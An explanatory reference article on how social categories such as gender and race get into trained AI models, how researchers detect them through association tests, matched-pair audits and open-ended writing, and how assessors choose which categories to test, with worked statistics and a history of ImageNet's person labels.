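# Social Categories in Trained AI Models: Detection, Ethical Assessment and Responsibility

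## What social categories in a trained model are and how they get there

A social category is a grouping of people, such as a race, a gender or an occupation, that others use to describe or treat them. AI models that write text, rank job applicants or caption images also use such groupings. A model acquires them in training, when software adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output fits a large body of data. Developers sometimes add a grouping deliberately, but more often it comes from the data and nobody notices it until someone tests for it. Computer scientists measure which groupings a model uses, and philosophers ask what a social category is, when using one is wrong, and whether people should keep the categories they have.

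In the best-known case, Kotek (2023), a linguist, gave OpenAI's ChatGPT four sentences that differed only in word order and pronoun. One was "The nurse yelled at the doctor because she was late." The doctor is more likely to be the late one, since people mostly yell at whoever is late, but ChatGPT answered that it was the nurse. It chose the nurse whenever the pronoun was "she" and the doctor whenever it was "he", although all four sentences are strictly ambiguous.

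*Quantifying ChatGPT’s gender bias*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan in AI Snake Oil, tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, on sentences with only one sensible reading, since an ambiguous sentence may have no wrong answer. For example, if a lawyer hires an assistant "because she needed help with many pending cases", "she" is the lawyer. GPT-4 got 26% of these sentences wrong when the right answer went against the usual gender of the job, and 8% when it matched.

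A model might instead always pick the subject of the sentence, or always the less powerful person. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) uses a test designed to rule out these habits. Each would produce its own pattern of answers across the four versions, and only a reliance on gender would make the answer change with the pronoun alone. The test used fifteen sets of sentences on four models. The models picked the stereotypically female occupation 6.8 times as often when the pronoun was female, picked the stereotypically male one 3.4 times as often when it was male, and remarked on the ambiguity 5% of the time. Yet when the sentence named "Mary, the doctor" and "John, the nurse", they got 97 to 99% right. A name therefore overrides the link between job and gender, which the meaning of a sentence often fails to do.

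Later models do better on some of this. In 2025, Kotek and three co-authors had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 640 short texts. The models changed a person's gender less than 5% of the time when the original used "he" or "she", but when it gave no gender, they often added one, typically "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that asking Meta's Llama 3 8B to reason step by step weakened its occupational stereotypes without changing their direction.

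But not every error of this kind comes from a stereotype. An old riddle depends on listeners overlooking that a surgeon could be a boy's mother. Researchers at Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system, rewrote it so that the surgeon was explicitly the father, and some models still answered "mother". The error came from the familiar riddle, since the stereotype that surgeons are men would have favored the correct answer. A wrong pronoun alone is therefore not enough to identify what in the model produced it.

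### Labels, associations and internal states

To say that a model "has" a gender category may mean any of three things.

A social category in a model may be an explicit label, which is easy to find because it appears in the output. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had a second model read thousands of machine-written stories and label the main character's gender as "male", "female" or "none". The label was right for 90.5% of the stories in which they had specified the gender themselves.

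Saying that a trained model contains a social category may mean that it has learned an association, a statistical link between the category and a trait, role or outcome. Such an association can't be detected from a single output. When Gadhia and colleagues left gender out of their prompts, the odds that a story would feature a woman were about eight times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and less than a hundredth as high for a carpenter as for an artist. Kapoor and Narayanan think corrections often disappoint because developers' later training fixes a model's explicit statements but leaves the learned correlations in place.

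Saying that a model has a social category may also mean that its internal states differ between groups. These states are long lists of numbers that the model computes while processing an input, and they may vary systematically with, for example, the user's gender. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a user's age, gender, education and economic status from the internal states of a Llama 2 chat model. The probes were very accurate, but *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that the wording of the conversations alone gives nearly the same accuracy.

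These three do not always occur together. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) took the average internal state for sentences in which a user claims expertise, subtracted the average for sentences in which a user claims to be a beginner, and used the difference to score expertise internally. They then added a phrase such as "I'm a woman" or "I'm Hispanic" to otherwise identical work questions. The internal expertise score changed with race and gender in several models, while the reading level of the answers hardly changed. The results for particular groups should be treated with caution, because a caption in the same paper reports no significant differences by gender or race and does not make clear which measure it means. Even so, a model may pass every test of its outputs and still distinguish between groups internally, and this is plausible enough to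 matter in practice.

### How training puts categories into a model

A language model is, in the strict sense, a probability distribution over words given the words around them. Rudolph, Shech and Tamir, in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, illustrate this with the unfinished sentence "In the morning, I enjoy". "Coffee" is a likely continuation, "sunshine" a less likely one, and "economic" hardly possible. In symbols, the model estimates

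P(wordₙ | wordₙ₋₁, …, wordₙ₋ₖ),

the probability of the word in position n given the k words before it. Training works by hiding words in existing text. The model assigns a probability to every candidate for the gap, and the software then nudges the model's parameters, which number in the billions, so that the word which really stood there would have come out slightly more probable. Some models practise on gaps in mid-sentence. Those behind chatbots mostly practise on the next word.

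Nobody has to label the text, because the hidden word is the correct answer. This makes training on trillions of words affordable, but it also means that nobody checks the patterns one by one. If "she" follows "nurse" more often than "he" does in the text, a model predicts better by giving "she" a higher probability, and training adjusts it to do so.

A mid-sized model turns input into a prediction through a few dozen layers, which are successive rounds of arithmetic. Each word or word fragment starts as a list of numbers, and each layer revises that list based on the surrounding text. The list at a given layer is the internal state at that point, and the last list yields the probabilities. A difference that helps prediction tends to show up somewhere in these numbers, although no entry is labelled "gender".

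In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) looked for occupational stereotypes at this level. Their test sentences introduce, for example, a technician as "they", mention a customer as "she", and leave a blank for the technician's pronoun. A model could fill the blank by recalling the technician's pronoun ("they"), repeating the latest pronoun ("she"), or falling back on the stereotype ("he"). The researchers copied parts of the model's internal state from one sentence into another and checked whether the pronoun changed. All three influences were active at once, often at different depths. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the stereotype was strongest at layer 7 and the other two at layer 14. A mixture of the three reproduced at least 91% of the models' answers. However, the parts of the state that carried the stereotype largely overlapped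 with those that carried correct recall, so the evidence for competing influences is better than the evidence that the stereotype has a distinct location.

Categories enter a trained model by more than one route, and the most direct is through labels. When developers train a model on examples that people have tagged, whoever wrote the list of tags has already chosen the categories. The model may still distort them. Rudolph and colleagues cite a set of images in which cooking was 33% more likely to involve women than men, and a model trained on those images widened the gap to 68%. Researchers also reuse existing lists of labels. Gadhia and colleagues worked with two genders because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, their point of comparison, counts workers in two.

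Social categories also enter a model less visibly, through the statistics of its training text. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) could trace this route because the makers of the OLMo models publish the training text. For each of 220 occupations, the study sampled 100,000 documents and counted male and female words in the sentences that mentioned the job. Only 28 occupations occurred more often with female words, "homemaker" most of all. The study then had the model write about the same occupations from neutral openings. The average occupation was 25 percentage points away from an even gender split in the training text and 35 points away in the model's writing. Some of that increase may be an artefact, because the count for the model's writing leaves out responses that mix male and female words, but its direction agrees with the cooking example.

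This stage produces a predictor of text, which developers then train into an assistant. They give it example answers to imitate, and they also use human preferences. Raters rank alternative answers under written rules, one of which may forbid stereotypes. A second model learns to reproduce the rankings, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. In the preference data for OLMo, the answers that raters accepted were less male-leaning than those they rejected, and the resulting model over-represented women in most occupations, though manual trades still had the fewest women.

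Gadhia and colleagues found a similar shift in the newer OLMo 3 and measured it after each stage of training. Relative to the raw predictor, the odds of a woman in a story of unstated gender were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers, 2.77 times after preference training, and 3.14 times after a final stage on tasks that a computer can mark. If the odds had been even at the start, the last figure would mean a woman in about three of every four stories. The margins of error for the three stages overlap a good deal, so the rise over the raw predictor is much more certain than the increase from each stage to the next. Part of the first jump may also reflect the prompts, which had to be different for the raw predictor. An excess of women in the example answers does not explain the shift, because female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% and mentions of the occupations in question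 leaned male.

People selected the text, wrote the examples and ranked the answers, but so far as one can tell from the published data, nobody decided that the model's stories should contain a higher proportion of women than the workforce does and yet hardly any women carpenters. Adam Ferguson wrote in 1767 that social institutions are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design", a remark that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018) places near the beginning of modern thinking about how social categories arise. It describes a model's categories well, and also the division of jobs between men and women that the training text recorded, which mostly came about without design too. Developers still have some control over the result, because they decide what goes into training and can test what comes out.

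### Categories as weighted typical features

The encyclopedia distinguishes what sets up a social category from what it takes to belong to it. In a trained model, training sets up the category. What it takes to belong is more puzzling, since a male nurse meets the definition of a nurse as fully as a female nurse does, and nothing in the doctor and nurse sentences suggests that the models had learned the wrong definition.

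Rudolph and colleagues attribute the problem to prototypes. In the psychological theory they draw on, a category has a set of weighted typical features, whatever its definition. For the colour of apples, the weights might be 70% red, 25% green and 5% yellow. The evidence for this theory is that people recognise typical members of a category faster, learn them earlier and are more likely to mention them when asked for examples. The theory fits language models closely, because a model completing "Apples are the color" produces such weights when it assigns probabilities to "red", "green" and "yellow".

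For nurses, the weight along the gender dimension falls heavily on "woman". About 85% of nurses in the United States were women in 2017, so a model that used female pronouns for nurses 85% of the time would match the facts, while one that did so 95% of the time would exaggerate. Whether matching the facts is enough is a separate question, and Rudolph and colleagues distinguish types of bias accordingly. The weights also support a group generalisation, "nurses are women", from which someone may draw conclusions about an individual, as when a hospital visitor mistakes a male nurse for a doctor.

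The weights come from what people write, which doesn't reliably match the actual population. Women were less represented in OLMo's training text than in the actual workforce. The model answers that Kotek and colleagues collected in 2023 were closer to people's impressions of who does which job than to official statistics, though they exaggerated both. Rudolph and colleagues believe that internet text is close enough to ordinary speech for a model to reveal the concepts of the people who wrote it, but they grant that this inference would fail if the two differed radically. This matters less to someone assessing the model itself, since the model has the weights either way. Some generalisations also don't come from a prototype, or at least not obviously. For example, people agree that mosquitoes carry West Nile virus while knowing that very few of them do.

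A model can have social categories without having concepts as people do. Rudolph and colleagues accept that storing prototype information amounts to having a concept in a thin sense, but they take no position on whether models have concepts in any richer sense. Kotek says the model is biased even though it has no beliefs.

### Which category, which better one, and how to get there

Astronomers once counted Pluto as a planet, came to think that a different concept of a planet would serve them better, and then had to get everyone else to adopt it. Rudolph and colleagues see the same three steps in any effort to repair a concept. They borrow their terms from the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who proposed revised concepts of race and gender. The operative category is the grouping in use, which for a model means the one that its behaviour or internal states show. The target category is the one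 that the model ought to use on reflection, if it ought to use any. Rudolph and colleagues hope to use the model to change how people think, but an assessor can also apply the same steps to the model's own categories.

A model may be using a different social category from the one a test was meant to find. For example, a model that always blames the nurse could be responding to gender or to rank, and it took four versions of each sentence to tell which.

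A model choosing a pronoun for an unnamed nurse has at least three possible targets: follow the workforce, split evenly, or assign no gender. Gadhia and colleagues compare their model with labour statistics but expressly decline to treat those statistics as a target. Kotek and co-authors do set a target for rewriting texts. The model must not add a gendered pronoun that the original lacked, but it may keep existing pronouns, use neutral ones or leave pronouns out.

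To get from the first to the second, developers can intervene at any point where categories enter, for instance by swapping "he" and "she" in the training text or changing the rules that raters follow. One attempt is seldom enough, because a change may affect something other than its target. Later training led OLMo 3 to produce more women across occupations, but carpenters and mechanics still ranked lowest for women's representation. A developer trying to weaken the link between gender and occupation would have had to check again which category the model was using.

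## Choosing which categories to look for

Finding out which categories a model uses has to begin with guesses, because almost every test compares groups that somebody named beforehand. In a matched-pair audit, for example, the model gets two inputs that are alike except for a cue to group membership, such as a name. Whoever wrote the inputs chose which groups the names stand for. If those groups are not castes, the audit will not find caste discrimination, however severe it is.

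### Racial categories

An assessor in the United States will often start with the Census Bureau's races, which allow comparison with official population figures. Those categories change, though. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, points out that the census used "Mulatto" from 1850 until 1920 and that Asians and Pacific Islanders have had separate categories only since 1997. The categories also suit some other countries poorly. In India, caste may matter more than race, and elsewhere skin tone or membership of an ethnic group such as the Roma may matter more. An assessor who applied the American categories to a hiring model in India would classify nearly every applicant as Asian and find no racial disparity, because there would be hardly anyone to compare them with.

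Researchers who specialise in fairness have not agreed on a scheme either. For *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) read 60 papers that mentioned race, all from the 2018 to 2020 meetings of FAccT, a leading fairness conference. Twenty-four never defined any racial categories, and 12 more used a placeholder that could stand for almost any group. The remaining 24 named specific races, using 14 different schemes between them. Eleven papers used a scheme with only Black and white people. Eight used more than two races, but they shared no standard list, and none of the 24 used the exact census categories. Only three explained what they did with people of more than one race. One put them in a "mixed" group, one counted them under "other", and one left them out.

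Nine of the 24 gave a reason for their choice. Some had kept the categories that came with the data, such as a combined field for race and ethnicity in the records of the Los Angeles City Attorney's office. Others used software that could handle only two groups, or followed earlier papers. Abdu and colleagues accept that different problems may call for different groups, but they want researchers to explain why the categories suit the problem. They also acknowledge that the conference has become more self-critical since 2020, so the counts describe the field's early practice.

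The choice of categories can determine what an audit finds. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of white applicants, 80% of Asian applicants and 40% of Black applicants, with equal numbers of Asian and Black applicants and no other groups. A comparison of white with non-white applicants would show a 60% approval rate for both. Abdu and colleagues warn that someone could choose a scheme because it hides such disparities. Governments have manipulated racial categories too. In a summary of the study, Abdu (2023) mentions an effort by Louisiana to disenfranchise Black voters by reclassifying multiracial Black residents as non-Black.

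More categories would expose the lender's disparity, but they also produce small groups, whose figures are unreliable. New York City's rules for auditing automated hiring tools let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wang notes that a group's size also depends on the place. American Indians and Alaska Natives make up about 3% of the US population but about 22% of Alaska's, so assessing a model used by an Alaskan employer requires local figures.

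In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) object that researchers tend to treat race as one variable with a handful of interchangeable values, which leaves out the history that gave each group its position. They ask for a full account of how a study chose and measured its categories. In *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, Mickel (2024) offers a form for this, CIRCSheets, on which developers record the racial categories they chose and how they assigned people to them.

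### Gender, perceived membership and level of detail

Studies of faces and other images of people have mostly used two genders. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) lists several such studies, including Buolamwini and Gebru's study of face-analysis systems. In their own work on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, Yang and colleagues used "male", "female" and "unsure". "Unsure" covered both pictures that were hard to make out and people whose gender expression fitted neither of the other labels, so readers cannot tell from the results how many there were of each.

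Using only two gender categories gives an assessor large samples and an easy comparison with labour statistics, but it can't show how a model treats nonbinary people. Wang estimates that this leaves out 1 to 2% of Americans, while using only Black and white as racial categories leaves out 11%. The two omissions also need different fixes. An assessor may learn something by counting a person with one Black and one white parent in both groups, but counting a nonbinary person as both a man and a woman would misdescribe them.

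Yang and colleagues recorded the gender that other people perceived, which may differ from how the person in the photograph would describe themselves. The right measure depends on the suspected harm. Perceived gender is the better measure for testing whether a model treats people differently because of how they look, but only people's own descriptions can reveal whether it calls them by the wrong gender. Race is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean how people identify, what they look like or how others classify them.

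In text, assessors often signal race through names. A name usually signals gender as well, so an audit with Black names usually tests Black men's names or Black women's names. Assessors who have real records can instead estimate race from surnames and addresses, but must allow for errors in the estimates.

Testing race and gender separately can also miss disparities between combinations of the two. If white women, white men, Black women and Black men apply in equal numbers, a model could favour white women and Black men over the other two groups and still show no average difference by race or by gender. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because six races, three genders and five age bands already make 90 groups. Wang recommends testing the combinations for which there is a specific reason, and notes that Kimberlé Crenshaw, who introduced the idea of intersectionality, needed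 only Black and white men and women to explain it. This approach can miss a disparity that nobody had a reason to expect.

A list of occupations can also be too broad or too detailed. A broad list would group the doctors and nurses in Kotek's sentences as hospital staff, and the opposite stereotypes about them could cancel out. A very detailed list makes distinctions that the evidence can't support. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, found separate categories for "professor" and "assistant professor", which overlap and would be hard to tell apart in a photograph.

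### Why different groups need different tests

Fairness researchers often write a formula for a "protected attribute" without specifying whether it means race, gender or something else. Wang argues that this ignores how discrimination differs between them. One prominent benchmark took 16 known stereotypes, such as that women should not work in science and engineering, and applied each to every group. It therefore also tested whether models agreed that Asians should not work in science and engineering, which is close to the opposite of the usual stereotype. A model's rejection of that statement reveals very little about how the model treats Asians.

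Another benchmark compared people over 60 with younger people, although the main US law against age discrimination in employment protects workers from about age 40. It also covered decisions ranging from loans to going on a date. Most people would object if gender affected a loan decision, but not if it affected someone's choice of date.

Wang uses the example of a chatbot that teaches algebra. For gender, the assessor might check that boys and girls get the same treatment. For race, identical treatment may be the wrong standard, because some research suggests that students learn better from word problems that fit their culture and language. Age matters because the chatbot should be suitable for teenagers without talking down to adults. Learning ability probably matters most, but it rarely appears on standard lists of protected groups.

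Wang accepts that general tests have advantages. A method for measuring pay gaps between men and women can also measure those faced by disabled people, whom researchers often overlook. Wang only asks researchers to justify each transfer of a method from one kind of group to another. That seems right, and this justification matters more for stereotypes and insults, whose content differs from group to group, than for gaps in pay or hiring.

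### Fixed labels and changing identities

*Subverting machines, fluctuating identities* (Lu, Kay and McKee, 2022) argues that even a carefully chosen list has a defect, because people keep changing the categories they use. The paper describes identity as something people work out with each other. One person applies a label, the other accepts, resists or adapts it, and over time its meaning changes. A model usually learns its labels from a fixed set of data, and the people it classifies have no way to challenge or adapt them. If many institutions act on its classifications, the old categories may last longer than they otherwise would.

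They criticise the assumptions that categories have sharp boundaries, that a person's membership stays the same everywhere, and that there is a true label to discover. In one of their examples, a man tells his employer's survey that he is heterosexual but looks only for men on a dating app. A system that combined both sources to check whether gay employees were treated fairly would have to pick one answer, and might expose something he had chosen not to disclose at work. Replacing sharp categories with a scale would not solve this, since no number expresses "how much of a woman" someone is in every setting.

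Lu and colleagues argue that machines should be held to a higher standard than people, who also make categorical judgements, because people can change their minds while a model's programmed categories stay fixed. This is somewhat overstated, because developers retrain models and newer text brings newer usage. Assessors also cannot avoid using labels, since measuring a disparity means counting people in groups. Still, the argument is a reason for assessors to record when and where they collected their labels, and to collect them again before reusing an old test.

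### ImageNet's labels for people

ImageNet shows how long an inherited list of categories can last. Its makers wanted pictures for as many English nouns as possible, so in 2009 they took their categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings that Princeton researchers had started in the 1980s. They searched the web for images of each noun and paid online workers to pick out the ones that matched. Workers saw one label at a time and could reject pictures but not the label. The collection grew to 14 million images in 21,841 categories, including 2,832 for people.

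The team had removed the terms that WordNet marked as offensive, but many others remained. In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen found labels for race, nationality, occupation, character and morality, including "failure, loser" on a child in sunglasses and "snob" on a woman asleep in an aeroplane seat. In 2019 they put ImageNet Roulette online, a model they had trained only on the categories for people. Visitors could upload a photograph and see how the model classified them. According to Axios' *The world through AI's eye* (2019), the labels included "woman", "person" and "microeconomist", and many results were racist.

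ImageNet's *Towards Fairer Datasets* statement explains that the team had already disabled downloads of the full collection in January 2019 and was reviewing the labels. Twelve graduate students marked 1,593 of the 2,832 categories as unsafe, either because the words were offensive or because they could offend when misapplied, as with religion and sexual orientation. Online workers then rated how easily each of the remaining 1,239 brought a picture to mind. The team recommended keeping only the 158 that scored at least 4 out of 5.

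This second test did not quite measure what the team needed. "Daughter" got the full 5 points, presumably because people could picture a daughter, although nothing in a photograph marks one woman as a daughter more than another. Search engines had also distorted the categories, because they return the most distinctive pictures. A search for "Bahamian", for example, finds people in traditional costume.

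ImageNet (2021) announced in March of that year that it had removed 2,702 categories, though the figures in Yang and colleagues' paper add up to 2,674. Luccioni and Crawford examined 65 image models and found that only one had used the cleaned version, although 20 of them dated from after its release. They also found problems among the 158 remaining categories. The pictures for "rapper" showed only Black men, and labels such as "friend" and "stranger" describe a relationship that a photograph cannot establish. They conclude that data sets should not assign categories to people at all.

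### How data scientists choose what to predict

ImageNet's makers adopted an existing list, but developers of predictive models often have to construct a category from whatever data they have. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about how they choose a target variable, the outcome a model learns to predict. If a school wants to identify students "at risk", for example, this choice largely determines which students the model will put in that group. The target variable may differ greatly from the target category, the grouping that the model ought to use.

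The interviewees usually tried an outcome they already had, looked at the results, and adjusted it, rather than starting with a definition and collecting data to fit it. One interviewee, who worked on university admissions, proposed predicting whether a student's college grade average would exceed 3.0, because other teams had done so. Others merged several outcomes into one, or replaced an outcome that proved hard to predict. They wanted the outcome to capture the intended concept, but also to be predictable, simple and usable elsewhere, and to need few resources.

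The interviewees were more willing to accept doubts about whether a variable captured the concept than to accept poor predictions of it, especially when the stakes seemed low. One required a score of 0.7 before continuing with a project, on a common scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The sample is small and came from the researchers' own professional networks, so it can't show how common this is, but it does show how a category can end up in a model mainly because it was easy to predict.

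In *Good classification matters* (2025), the philosopher Sebastian Köhler argues that data scientists who make such choices are doing conceptual engineering, that is, evaluating and revising concepts. He thinks they do this at every stage of their work, including when they train and test models. The interviews partly support him. A university that selects applicants by their chance of exceeding a 3.0 average has adopted a fairly specific idea of a promising student, even if nobody meant to revise the old one. (It may also just have confused the concept with its measure.) But the interviewees often made these choices for convenience, and a good revision of a concept would have to start from what the concept is for.

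### Finding groups that are not on the list

An assessor can also find groups through unsupervised learning, in which a program sorts items by similarity without using labels. Benthall and Haynes, in *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018), recommend this because a system that ignores race will reproduce the racial inequality in its data, while a system that uses racial categories relies on classifications that are themselves products of that inequality. They suggest first searching the data for patterns of segregation, then using the groups this reveals. Such a search might find a divide between neighbourhoods that matches no census category.

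Assessors can also use a program to cluster the inputs a model got wrong, then look for what the people in each cluster have in common. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal states into many features, may reveal a grouping that nobody thought to test for.

All these methods still require human judgement, because someone has to choose the data and interpret the clusters. Lu and colleagues criticise a study of human-robot collaboration that clustered people's behaviour into a few "types", because those people had no say in defining the types. Naming a cluster can also be contentious, for example when deciding whether a cluster of certain postcodes is a racial group. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that deciding what counts as a stand-in for race is a normative and political question, which statistics alone can't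 settle. Clustering can also miss small or scattered groups, so it is better as a supplement to a list than as a replacement.

Sometimes the results show that the list of categories was wrong. A leftover category may consist mostly of one group. In 2000, for example, 97% of the Americans under "some other race" were Hispanic. In one of the papers that Abdu and colleagues read, the most significant difference was between people of "unknown" race and everyone else. The researchers discounted the result because "unknown" is not a social group. They may have been right, but the difference could also mean that officials recorded race more carefully for some people than for others, which is worth checking before setting the result aside.

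A group may also be too mixed for its average to be informative. For example, a model may work well for wheelchair users but fail deaf people, and an average across all disabled people can hide the difference. Interviewing members of the group can help identify where to divide it. If the people who apply the labels often disagree about who belongs in which category, the categories probably need clearer definitions or different boundaries.

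The most direct check is to repeat the test with another list. The lender's disparity appears when Asian and Black applicants are counted separately. An assessor can also vary something not on the list, such as a job title or a postcode, while keeping the rest of the input the same. If this changes the output more than the listed cues do, the model is probably relying on a grouping that the list left out.

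## Finding categories in what a model writes and decides

An assessor with a list of categories can start by examining the model's output, which requires no access to its internal states. The four main procedures are association tests, matched-pair audits, open-ended writing, and comparison with human ratings or official statistics. A model can do well on one and badly on another, so an assessor needs to know what each can miss.

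### Association tests

Older language software gave each word one fixed list of numbers, called a word embedding, based on the words that tend to appear near it. Words used in similar ways got similar lists. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) turned this similarity into a test for stereotypes, the word-embedding association test.

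The test needs four lists of words. S and T contain the words under test, for example science words ("math", "algebra") and arts words ("poetry", "literature"). A and B contain words for the two groups, such as "man" and "he" in A and "woman" and "she" in B. For each tested word c, the assessor computes

g(c) = mean of cos(c, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(c, b) over all b in B.

Here cos(c, a) is the cosine of the angle between the two words' embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A positive g(c) means that the word is closer to the male words. The effect size, as *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) states it, is then

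d = (mean of g over S − mean of g over T) / standard deviation of g over S and T together.

If d is positive, science words lean more male than arts words. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the assessor shuffles the tested words between S and T many times and counts how often the shuffled lists produce a larger one.

Because d is divided by the standard deviation, it can be large even when the scores differ very little. Suppose that four science words each score 0.01 and four arts words each score −0.01. The effect size is about 1.87, and it would be the same if the scores were 0.3 and −0.3. If science words and arts words lean equally far towards men, d is zero, however far they lean. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) proves that a low effect size doesn't guarantee low bias. The test can therefore confirm a stereotype but, as *Semantic Properties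 of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) points out, it can't prove that there is none.

In newer models, the list of numbers for a word depends on the sentence around it. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) adapted the test by putting the same words into short sentences such as "he likes math" and comparing the probabilities the model gave those words. Assessors of chatbots now mostly look at answers, decisions and longer writing.

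Association measures are still useful for searching a very large vocabulary. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) measured how male or female about 100,000 English words and phrases were in each of 12 language models, then compared this with people's ratings of how concrete the words were. In all 12 models, more abstract terms tended to be more male, an association that hardly anyone would have put on a list of stereotypes to test. On a scale from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), the most female tenth of terms averaged 3.42 and the most male tenth 2.83. The link is weak for any single word, because the average correlation was −0.17, which means gender accounts for about 3% of the variation in concreteness.

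Guilbeault and Desikan also had a model classify the faces in about 12 million Google images, and it classified 67% as male. More abstract search terms returned a larger share of male faces, but much of this effect arose because searches that returned no faces were scored as 0% male. Excluding those searches shrinks the correlation from −0.22 to −0.07. None of these measurements shows which gender a model would give a person whose gender is unspecified. Testing that requires having the model write about such a person.

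### Matched-pair audits

Researchers have run matched-pair audits on mortgage decisions, for example. In a hypothetical audit, an assessor gives a lending model 1,500 pairs of applications. The two applications in each pair are identical except for the applicant's name, which suggests one group or the other. The model approves only the first group's applicant in 60 pairs and only the second's in 30. It makes the same decision on both applicants in the other 1,410.

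The gap in approval rates is

(60 − 30) / 1,500 = 0.020, or 2.0 percentage points.

Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from one sample of pairs to another, is

√(60 + 30 − (60 − 30)² / 1,500) / 1,500 = √89.4 / 1,500 ≈ 0.0063.

The 95% interval is 0.020 ± 1.96 × 0.0063, or about 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points. It excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the names had no effect, the 90 pairs with different decisions should split roughly evenly. A split as uneven as 60 to 30 would then happen only about twice in a thousand audits.

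The pairing matters because both applicants in a matched pair have the same income and debts, so differences in these can't add noise to the comparison. If the model approves about half of all applicants, an assessor who treated the two groups as unrelated samples would get an interval from about −1.6 to 5.6 points and could not rule out a gap of zero.

However, the calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If all 1,500 come from five applications and ten names, the true uncertainty is larger than the calculated one. Chatbots also choose their words partly at random and may decide the same application differently on two attempts. Testers can measure how often that happens by including some pairs of identical applications. Random changes should favour each group about equally, so they don't explain the gap of 2.0 points, but they may account for many of the 90 pairs in which the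 decisions differed.

An average gap can also hide opposite effects. For example, half of the pairs could be engineers and half nurses. Among the engineers, the model might approve only the first group's applicant in 50 pairs and only the second group's in 5. Among the nurses, those counts might be 10 and 25. The totals would still be 60 and 30, but the first group would have an advantage of 6.0 points among engineers and a disadvantage of 2.0 points among nurses.

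In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026), researchers asked four chatbots to predict the sex of patients. All four labelled every psychiatry and rheumatology patient female and every cardiology and urology patient male, although their overall rates differed, with ChatGPT choosing "female" in 70% of cases and Gemini in 36%. Any of them could have reached 50% overall with a suitable mix of specialties.

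Names may signal class as well as race. In the United States, parents' education and income influence what they call their children. A name that suggests a Black applicant may therefore suggest a poorer one than the white name in the same pair, and a gap in how the model treats the two could reflect race, class or both. An assessor can use birth records to choose names given by parents with similar education, test many names for each group, and compare richer-sounding with poorer-sounding names within one race. A gap caused by class would still harm people with those names, but the operative category would be class rather than race, and the remedy would be different.

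The same design works for writing. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 models for bedtime stories for a daughter or a son, keeping the storyteller's role and the family's country the same within each comparison. It used published dictionaries to count words in the 62,873 stories it kept. Words for agency (roughly, taking charge and getting things done) were 8.5% more frequent in stories for sons, and words for communion (warmth towards others) were 6.7% less frequent. The largest differences were in words for assertiveness, which were 18.9% more frequent for sons, and sociability, which were 14.4% less frequent.

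These are differences of emphasis, since nearly all the stories used both agency and communion words. The differences also varied by model. For sons, GPT-4.1 used barely more agency words but fewer communion words, while Gemma 3 12B used more agency words and about as many communion words. A score combining the two measures would make these models look alike.

Counting words is fairly crude, too. The counts covered every character in a story, so an assertive word in a story for a son might describe a dragon. When three people compared 50 pairs of stories, their judgments matched the word counts better for some qualities than for others. The researchers also counted words about careers, but found only 320 in the collection, far too few to compare most models reliably.

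### Open-ended writing

In another kind of test, the assessor leaves a person's gender or race unstated and records what the model supplies. The prompt gives no hint that the test is about gender. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, used talking animals because they suspected that developers had corrected how models write about doctors and nurses but not how they write about animals. Six models completed 23,800 very short stories. They made the animal male in 40.6% of the stories and female in 2.2%. In the rest, they mostly wrote "it" or repeated the animal's name.

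For comparison, 1,327 readers of The Pudding, an online magazine, had completed an almost identical story. Of those stories, 39.9% had a male animal and 13.4% a female one. The models produced male animals about as often as people did, animals of no stated gender more often, and female animals far less often. When the models gave the animal a gender, it was female only about 5% of the time, compared with 25% for the readers. The readers were volunteers and may not be typical, but the difference is large, and an assessor who counted neutral stories as a success would have missed it.

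Open-ended tests are very sensitive to wording. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew men more than 90% of the time when asked for "a human being" or "an individual", but 72.5% of the people it drew for "someone" looked female. Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew men less than 15% of the time with every wording. Pooling the two generators' images would have made the generators look much more balanced than either was.

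Translating a test can unintentionally add a gender cue. German has two ordinary nouns for a person of any gender, the grammatically feminine "die Person" and the grammatically masculine "der Mensch". Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found that such seemingly neutral nouns can influence the gender of the characters that models describe. It's safer to use several wordings than to rely on one of these nouns, and to report the result for each, since an average would hide an exception like "someone".

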